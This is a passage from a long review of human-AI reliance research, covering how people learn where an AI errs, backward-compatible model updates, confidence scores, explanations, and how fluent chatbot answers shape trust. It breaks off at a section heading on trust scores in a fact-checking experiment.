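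Randomness was a bigger obstacle. In versions where Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong on the rest, the share of players who made the best choice still rose over time. In a version where Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to 50%, although players who knew the rule could have chosen correctly at least 85% of the time.

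The payoffs may partly explain this failure. When Marvin was always right on objects outside the rule, players earned 4 cents each time they accepted its answer on one. When it was wrong on 15% of them, accepting earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Players therefore had much less to gain from working out the rule and lost little by pressing "compute" every time.

Each version had only 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those players may have tried and failed to learn, so the results probably make the learning look easier than it was. Real AI systems are also more likely to resemble the version most players failed at, with some errors on every kind of case. Even people who know the rules may struggle, since *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) reports that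 people can misapply rules shown on their screen.

### When an update moves the boundary

When a developer improves an AI, what users have learned about it can become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and accepts the wrong predictions.

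The researchers tested this with the same assembly-line game. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds and 85% for the next 75. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. Players whose update only removed errors earned more than they would have without an update, but those who faced new errors earned less than they would have with the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the boundary again.

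The size of the penalty made this outcome likely. A player who knew the boundary perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over 75 rounds, the better AI was worth at most 15 cents more, and a player who accepted one new error lost 16 cents. If errors had cost 4 cents, about four of them would have cancelled the gain. The benefit of a more accurate AI also keeps growing with use, while people have to relearn the boundary only once per update. An update that lowers earnings over 75 rounds could therefore still raise them over a year, unless another update comes first.

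Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The versions trained on more data ranked cases by risk better in all six comparisons, but their scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

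These scores are probably much lower than those for a typical update to a mature product. If a new version is right more often than the old one, it can score 0.40 only if the old one was right in no more than 62.5% of cases. In the hospital example, the new version is wrong about only two patients in 100, so its score can't be lower than about 0.98. Even a score that high would not make the update safe if both patients were elderly and the doctor had stopped checking the AI's advice on elderly patients, because the score is an average and doesn't show whether the new errors fall in cases that users no longer check.

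A developer can reduce the problem by changing what the new version is trained to minimize:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The extra term penalizes new errors, and a larger λ makes the penalty heavier. On the three prediction tasks, Bansal and colleagues could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but raising it to a high level clearly reduced performance.

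### Judging difficulty by human standards

People who use a chatbot can't look for a rule about small circles, because they ask it about many subjects, and even two questions on the same subject may have little in common. One shortcut is to assume that questions that are hard for a person will also be hard for the AI.

This works well for people. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add two fractions, and someone who can't add fractions will probably fail at the equation. Suppose a strong student answers 99% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones correctly, a weak student answers 80% and 20% correctly, and a teacher initially thinks a new student is equally likely to be either. By Bayes' rule, the teacher should revise that view after one answer as follows.

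| First answer | Chance that the student is strong | Chance of getting a hard question right next |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Easy question, right | 55% | 53% |
| Hard question, right | 80% | 68% |
| Hard question, wrong | 20% | 32% |
| Easy question, wrong | 5% | 23% |

In this human-ability model, failing an easy question is the most informative result, because a strong student would almost never do so, while answering one correctly reveals very little. But if an AI's errors are unrelated to how hard people find a question, failing an easy question is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

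Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They expected people to treat an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy, and its successes on tasks they find hard, as strong evidence about its overall ability. In their laboratory experiments, people did make this assumption, and it distorted their beliefs about the AI's performance in predictable ways.

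The mistake can lead people to abandon a good system because it failed at something trivial, or to trust a poor one after an impressive success. The 2025 version of the paper also reports a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. The answers shown to potential users were equally uninformative, but those less like what people would expect from a human significantly reduced trust and later use. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that making an AI seem human can backfire, because it encourages people to judge it by human standards.

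*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the human notion of difficulty didn't apply to the language model in Dreyfuss and Raux's work. It also describes another 2024 study with similar findings, in which people saw how an agent did on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model. The same paper traces the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to 2023, when researchers used it to describe how GPT-4 did well on some tasks and badly on others that seemed similar.

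How hard people find a question can still sometimes indicate how hard it is for AI. Human and language-model errors overlapped in the forecasting and AI safety questions discussed earlier. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that people and AI respond alike to difficulty when they reason about content moderation dilemmas, although this doesn't necessarily mean they make the same errors. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, and newer ones will make fewer mistakes and probably different ones, so the finding that people judge AI by human standards is more likely to last than any finding about which errors an AI makes.

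### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find that people are especially reluctant to use an AI system that fails at easy tasks. The researchers had expected this reluctance, which would follow if people judge AI by human standards. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The diagrams had three to seven linked boxes, sometimes with a fork. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

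Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The price was random, and they paid it only if their bid was at least as high, so it was best to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed half the time, for example, should bid 25 cents. The last column below converts the average bids into the chances of success they imply.

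| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

More failures clearly lowered the bids, but not by much. When the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%, the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only 12 percentage points. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so some may have bid low even after a good demonstration because they doubted their own prompts, or because they disliked gambling.

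People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who saw it fail on complex ones bid 25. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise enough that the true effect could be about three cents, as large as the effect of seeing two more failures. In a questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams did more damage to people's expectations that AI would make them productive, and that difference was statistically significant. Easy errors may therefore have hurt the tool's reputation a little, but they had no clear effect on how much people would pay to use it.

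Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two properties of an AI's frontier. *Alignment* is how closely the frontier matches what users expected, and *clarity* is how certain users are about where it lies. People rely on calculators without hesitation because a calculator's abilities are clear, even though no person is brilliant at arithmetic but unable to speak. In the experiment, a pattern of failures on the five simplest diagrams was about as easy to see as one on the five most complex. The researchers made both patterns easier to see by showing the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty.

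This could reconcile the result with Dreyfuss and Raux's if the AI's errors in their experiments formed no pattern that participants could easily see. But the studies differ in other ways. A diagram with seven boxes is not very hard for a person, so participants may not have found the failures on simpler diagrams especially strange. An average bid also can't show whether people expected the tool to keep failing on the same kind of diagram. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, and nobody seems to have varied alignment and clarity separately.

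### One general ability or several

The table about the strong and weak students was based on a single ability, but people can be good at history and bad at maths. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested how far people expect an AI's ability to vary by topic too. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either an AI or another person. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the human partners.

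A third of the participants never saw any scores. On each set of 12 questions, they rated human partners 0.8 points above themselves and AI partners 3.0 points (25 percentage points) above. The others saw the true scores after every set, and their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate humans. Participants also rated themselves generously. Those paired with a weak partner ended up rating themselves about equal to it, although they were on average about three points better.

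Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, which researchers in education use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a test:

expected score = f(ability − difficulty)

Here f converts the difference into a number of correct answers. In one fitted version of the model, participants treated their partner as having a single ability, and in another, a separate ability for each topic. The second version predicted later estimates more accurately, so participants noticed that their partners were better at some topics than others.

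However, participants who thought an AI was good at one topic tended to think it was good at the others too. They assumed this much less about people, even though the real scores of the AI and human partners varied across topics in similar ways. After the first round, participants paired with weaker AIs lowered their estimates for all four topics, so an AI's failure on art history also made them more pessimistic about its maths. Their initial estimates for maths and video games had already been too low.

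These participants also seem to have relied less on human standards than Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did. When people who saw no scores thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for a human partner but gave an AI about the same score as before. This may be because a topic that one person knows little about isn't necessarily hard for everyone. Someone who knows nothing about art history can still expect a machine full of facts to do well on it. Participants also rated whole sets rather than single questions, so they had less reason to think about which questions a person would find hard. And few people had much experience with chatbots in January 2023.

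People also tend to decide that a language model either can or can't do something, according to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026). This overlooks tasks on which the model is right, say, 60% of the time, where users would gain most from checking its work. The paper also describes a tendency to see voice assistants in physical devices as specialists rather than all-purpose systems, so a product's form may affect how widely people generalize.

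### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people carry their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. They had 240 American adults do three tasks in random order with help from the same simulated assistant. It was right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning day trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

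Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 decisions in all. In each round, participants either answered a question themselves or handed it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. After every round, they estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People's estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. If their estimate at the end of one task was ten points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3.0 points higher. A simpler analysis, which made less allowance for lasting differences between people, gave 4.3 points. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 85% of the time would therefore begin the next task with an estimate about 13 to 19 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task at 40%.

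Some of this link could come from optimists giving high estimates in every task. But the order of the tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left people's earlier estimates out of the model. Once they included those estimates, actual accuracy had no detectable effect. This suggests that the AI's performance influenced expectations for the next task by changing what people believed about the AI.

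Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. Participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant, and they could reasonably suspect that a system that fails at grammar is badly made. Whether three or four points in ten is too much depends on how closely the abilities of real systems are correlated, which the experiment couldn't show because the researchers set the accuracy levels themselves.

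Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. Before starting, they said how they would change their estimate if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The researchers used these answers to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief and how far each result should move it. The person described earlier, whose confidence in chatbots was equivalent to having seen 17 right answers out of 20, should drop from 85% to 81% after one error. At the rate in this experiment, they would drop only to 83%.

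Many participants gave answers that were hard to interpret, such as that a wrong answer would raise their estimate. The strictest analysis used fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds, but looser rules that kept more of them gave almost the same result.

The reported coefficients imply that a ten-point increase in belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a ten-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Spitzer and Holstein instead found that self-ratings mattered more, but their participants never saw how the AI had performed. The difference between the two effects in the newer experiment is also small enough to be due to chance.

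Together, the estimates suggest that carry-over that makes people 13 points more optimistic at the start of a task would raise their odds of delegating by roughly 30%, whether or not the AI is good at that task. Participants in the experiment could begin to correct misplaced optimism after one round because they saw every result, which chatbot users rarely do.

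## Confidence scores, explanations and fluent wording as signs of accuracy

An AI's output often contains signs of how likely it is to be right. A classifier can attach a probability to its prediction or highlight the words that led to it, and a chatbot can write "I am not sure" or explain its answer at length. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, these signs can change from one answer to the next, so they could help users spot errors, but only if they differ between right and wrong answers.

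### Calibrated confidence scores

A *confidence score* is the AI's estimate of the chance that one particular answer is right. Scores are *well calibrated* if they match the results, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right, 60% of those with a score of 60%, and so on. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar scores and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

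calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average score − share right|

Suppose an AI is right on 49 of 50 clear cases and 31 of 50 unclear ones, which is 80% overall, while the user is right 70% of the time on both kinds. The user treats each of the AI's confidence scores as its actual chance of being right, and follows its advice whenever the score is above 70%.

| Scores on clear and unclear cases | Calibration error | User follows the AI on | Final accuracy |
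|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 62% | 0 | Clear cases only | 84% |
| 80% and 80% | 0 | All cases | 80% |
| 99% and 85% | 12 points | All cases | 80% |
| 65% and 55% | 20 points | No cases | 70% |

With the scores in the first row, the user does better than the user or the AI could alone. The scores in the second row are just as well calibrated, but they are all the same, so they don't help the user sort cases. The overconfident scores in the third row still rank the clear cases above the unclear ones, but a user who takes them literally never sees a reason to step in. The same user gets no benefit from the AI with the underconfident scores in the last row.

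Researchers use the *area under the curve*, or AUC, to measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 means they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The AUC is 0.5 in the second row and 0.78 in the other three.

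Even scores that sort cases well improve decisions only if they identify cases where people are more accurate than the AI. If the same user were right on 90% of the clear cases and 50% of the unclear ones, they should follow the AI on both kinds, with or without the calibrated scores.

*AI, Take the Wheel* found that when humans and AI disagreed in its quiz tournaments, relying on the AI's confidence identified the right answer hardly more often than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with a confidence score of 93%, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different teams had built these systems, so a score of 90% from one didn't necessarily mean the same as 90% from another.

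Users can learn to correct for a miscalibrated score if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (*Learning to Trust*, 2026) showed 200 people a cloud of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour was most common, and the AI's confidence score. Participants judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were actually equally common and the AI was right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the scores meant.

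| Type of score | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people who saw overconfident scores accepted 62% of the wrong answers as right, but by the end they accepted only 19%. Reversed scores, which were higher for wrong answers than for right ones, were much harder to learn. In the group that saw reversed scores, Li and Steyvers classed 44% of people as non-learners, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

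Learning was unusually easy in this experiment because participants got feedback after every trial and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge could have been correct 97% of the time. Ordinary users, with less informative scores and less feedback, would need many more cases to learn as much.

### Whether people act on the score

Rechkemmer and Yin tested how people use confidence scores when they also have accuracy figures. They gave 1,224 online workers the speed-dating task and told them the model had been right on either 60% or 90% of earlier cases. Each prediction came with a confidence score, which was always between 50% and 80% for some participants and between 80% and 100% for others. After twenty dates, participants learned that the model had predicted either 55% or 95% of them correctly.

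Before that feedback, higher confidence scores clearly raised people's estimates of how likely a prediction was to be right, by about seven percentage points among those who saw the less accurate model. There was only weak evidence that higher scores also made people follow the model more.

The table shows the effects after the feedback as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

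| Measure | Higher confidence scores | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prediction is right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | None detected | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | None detected | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | None detected | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Confidence scores had the largest effect on what people believed about a prediction but no detectable effect on whether they followed it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people switch to the model's answer only when their belief in it passes some threshold. Someone who is 75% sure of their own answer has no reason to switch when their belief in the model's rises from 60% to 67%. People may also have partly copied the score when they reported their belief, since both were numbers between 0 and 1. Or they may have regarded accuracy as a fact and confidence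 as only an estimate.

Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the comparison only shows whether people follow a generally confident model more than a generally unconfident one, not whether they use differences between scores to decide which predictions to follow. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people trusted a model more on cases where its confidence was high.

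*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar effect on belief. People were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation they saw made no detectable difference to their confidence.

Whether showing an AI's confidence improves decisions may depend on the AI. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people sorted 192 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, before and after seeing an AI's advice. Some saw only the AI's top choice. Others saw all the categories shaded green, darker where the AI was more confident. The table shows how the shaded display changed the odds that people's final answer was correct and the odds that they changed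 their first answer.

| AI compared with the average person | Odds of a correct final answer | Odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About equal | No significant change | 41% higher |
| Better | 14% higher | 30% lower |

With the most accurate AI, people who saw its confidence changed their answers less often but were right more often, perhaps because the confidence display helped them reject some bad advice. With the least accurate AI, they changed their answers more often and did worse. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that this AI's scores misled people because they were the most poorly calibrated of the three, but couldn't confirm this because they couldn't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy.

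Besides confidence, the display showed the AI's second and third choices, which gave people more alternatives to switch to. Each version of the experiment had only 20 to 24 participants, and the analysis as described doesn't account for lasting differences between participants, so the smaller effects are less certain than they look. The safest conclusion is that displaying confidence isn't always an improvement, especially for a weak system whose scores nobody has checked.

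### Explanations

Developers often add explanations in the hope that users will notice when the reasoning is bad. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) ran an early test of this idea in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They had 327 people label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label the same tweets again with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw four highlighted words that had driven the classifier's decision, some saw words picked at random, and some saw no highlighting. The table gives their average trust, as measured by a questionnaire.

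| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Words that drove the decision | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered far more than explanations, and no kind of explanation raised reported trust. Random highlighting lowered trust in the moderately accurate classifier, which suggests that people noticed when the highlighted words made no sense.

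Behaviour didn't follow the same pattern. When the best classifier was wrong, people who had first answered correctly switched to its wrong answer 36% of the time if they saw a genuine explanation, 17% if they saw random words and 6% if they saw no explanation. But this classifier was wrong about only one tweet in each set of 15, and each group had roughly thirty people, so these percentages are based on very few decisions.

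Later research gives a more reliable estimate of how explanations affect decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between answers with or without help. The explanations highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or described what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people with the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is about one extra right answer in a hundred.

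Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomization or selective reporting. The gain over advice alone was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no detectable difference.

People can make a gain this small without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. In the running example, only the AI was right in 24 cases and only the user was right in 14. An explanation that made the user switch to the AI's answer in an extra 10% of both groups would correct 2.4 answers and spoil 1.4, a net gain of one correct answer per hundred cases. Explanations that are merely persuasive can therefore raise average accuracy slightly if the AI is better than the user, and lower it if the AI is worse.

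In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of an AI's advice and its explanation by revealing them one after the other. They gave 27 people up to 16 puzzles that required finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, and told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The explanation was either a heat map of the image or a text written by a language model.

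| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate but not more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly, without improving accuracy. Because the explanation always came last, and no group looked at the puzzle a third time without one, some of the rise in confidence could have come from the third look itself. The third look is less likely to explain the lack of any gain in accuracy, because if it had any effect, it should have helped.

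The same paper reports a very different result for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people to four kinds of help from an AI that was right on six of the ten questions.

| Help | Accuracy | Agreed with right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
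| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people answering LSAT questions accepted more right advice and corrected more wrong advice, and they did better than the AI's 60%. Persuasion alone can't produce that pattern. The explanations probably helped because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question. Text about a pattern of shapes is hard to compare with the picture, and in a separate experiment with shape puzzles, people who saw the language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of the wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people, but the advantage on the LSAT questions was large. Haag's small average may therefore include some kinds of task where explanations help a lot.

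People may rely on the wrong features of an explanation when judging whether an AI's answer is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question predicted whether the answer was right, but the human players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface. Still, explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

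### What readers infer from a chatbot's text

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence in an answer. Users usually see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) compared the models' confidence with people's confidence in the answers they read. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o for trivia. In the first round of experiments, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

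The readers' estimates had a much higher calibration error than the models' internal confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated the answers' accuracy. Their estimates were also much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal confidence therefore contained a lot of information about which answers were wrong that readers couldn't get from the text.

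Some of the overestimation comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of the full set correctly. A reader who expected the usual mix of questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy even with good judgement. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

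In the second round, another 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose strongly with the certainty expressed. The researchers also varied the length of the answers. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long versions, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for the short ones. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

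In this experiment, longer explanations made people think the answers were more likely to be right but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Unlike length, a statement of certainty could be a useful sign of accuracy if it reflected the model's internal confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated that improvement by keeping only the readers' estimates for answers whose wording fit the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. People had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another, they were right on 33% of those questions, compared with the model's 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much when readers don't have a better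 one, although in ordinary life they could look it up or ask someone else.

The researchers offer two possible reasons why the text sounds surer than the model's probabilities warrant. Developers train language models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. A model may also produce text that fits an answer it has already given, whether or not that answer was likely to be right. The experiments didn't test either explanation. The three models are well behind current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

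More recent evidence suggests that confident-sounding errors remain hard to spot. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared people's impressions of genuine answers, invented ones and refusals. Participants rated definite answers about 46 points more confident than refusals, but genuine answers only about 10 points more confident than invented ones. Most invented answers gave them little sign of uncertainty.

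### Answers to questions people would otherwise leave blank

A fluent AI answer may also affect whether people attempt a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI chose whether to consult it. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically.

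Some participants in the last three experiments earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
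| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were right on 9.2% of the questions, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Since the total number of right answers fell, the AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

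Only experiment 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People who declined to answer probably reported low confidence, which would lower the average without AI, but this can't explain much of the gap. Even if the 17% who declined had all reported zero, the remaining answers would average only about 36.

This misplaced confidence cost people money. The reported shares imply that people in experiment 2 who had money at stake lost about one cent per question without AI and about six cents with it. Because rewards and penalties were equal, answering paid only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Those with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so choosing to answer was sensible, but they were wrong to believe the answers were probably right.

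People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 in experiment 2, and those with access to AI gave more right answers. But people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The AI was unreliable on these questions, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked ones it would get wrong. People who have found that chatbots usually answer factual questions correctly have good reason to answer when one gives a definite reply. The experiments show that the AI's answers gave people too little warning of the errors, but they don't show that trusting those answers was unreasonable from the start.

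The fall in accuracy is also little guide to ordinary use, because it results from the choice of questions. If the AI had been right on 85% of them, people who copied every answer would have scored 85%, and fewer "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually correct.

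The experiments show what can happen when an AI gives a definite but wrong answer, which even much better systems still do. But they can't show that fluency caused the effect, because the researchers didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy or hesitant ones. They also didn't compare the AI with a stranger or a search engine. A one-word answer written on a card might have had a similar effect.

It is also unclear whether wrong advice usually raises people's confidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, and in the last round a deceptive AI replaced the normal assistant without their being told. Accuracy fell to around 20% on questions where people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but confidence was about the same across all conditions. People in this study could check the video, and those given the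 deceptive AI had already used a good assistant. In both papers, people often accepted wrong answers they couldn't judge, but confidence rose a lot only on the film questions in the other paper.

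## Reported trust and usefulness, and whether they predict behaviour

An employer that introduces an AI system can easily ask staff whether they trust it and find it useful, but recording which advice they accept and whether the advice was right takes far more work. A questionnaire can replace those records only if people who rate a system highly also follow its advice.

### The technology acceptance model

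The best-known theory linking such ratings to behaviour is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. It predicts whether people will use a computer system from its perceived usefulness, which Davis defined in terms of job performance, and its *perceived ease of use*, the belief that using it will take little effort. Both beliefs strengthen the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to use. Ease of use also works indirectly, because a system that takes less effort may seem more useful.

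Davis tested questionnaires on perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use with 152 users of four computer programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use one in future. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the proportion of variation two measures share, so perceived usefulness and reported use shared about 40% of their variation.

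These correlations are high partly because the same people rated the program's usefulness and reported how much they used it. Someone who has just called a program useful may also say that they use it a lot. In a second 1989 paper, Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw followed 107 users of a word processor for 14 weeks. Users' intentions after a one-hour introduction correlated only 0.35 with their use 14 weeks later, accounting for about 12% of the variation in use. Intentions measured at the end correlated 0.63 with use.

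Li, Lai and Wang (2025) report in *From Tools to Agents* that researchers have since applied the model to AI in healthcare, the arts and legal services. They argue that the model suits AI as a tool but leaves out how people respond to AI that acts on its own, where human likeness and human control also matter. Their meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from 136 studies, covering over 119,000 people, found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI in place of a human. Acceptance depended on the AI's capability, its role, the breadth of its expertise and how human it seemed.

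Li and colleagues define acceptance to include favourable beliefs and feelings, intentions to use AI, and actual first use. This definition makes sense for estimating how well disposed people are towards AI overall, but an average over all of these can't show whether the people with the most favourable attitudes are the ones who use AI, let alone follow its advice.

Using a system and following one of its recommendations are separate decisions, and the technology acceptance model is about the first. A radiologist may open an AI's reading of every scan because it is quick to check, and still reject much of what it recommends. The user in the running example consults the AI on all 100 cases but switches to its answer in only 22. Using a system well includes rejecting its wrong advice, so people who find an AI useful won't necessarily accept more of its advice. In Colombatto and colleagues'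 planning experiment, confidence in the AI strongly predicted whether people asked for advice but only weakly predicted how closely they followed it.

### Trust scores in a fact-checking experiment

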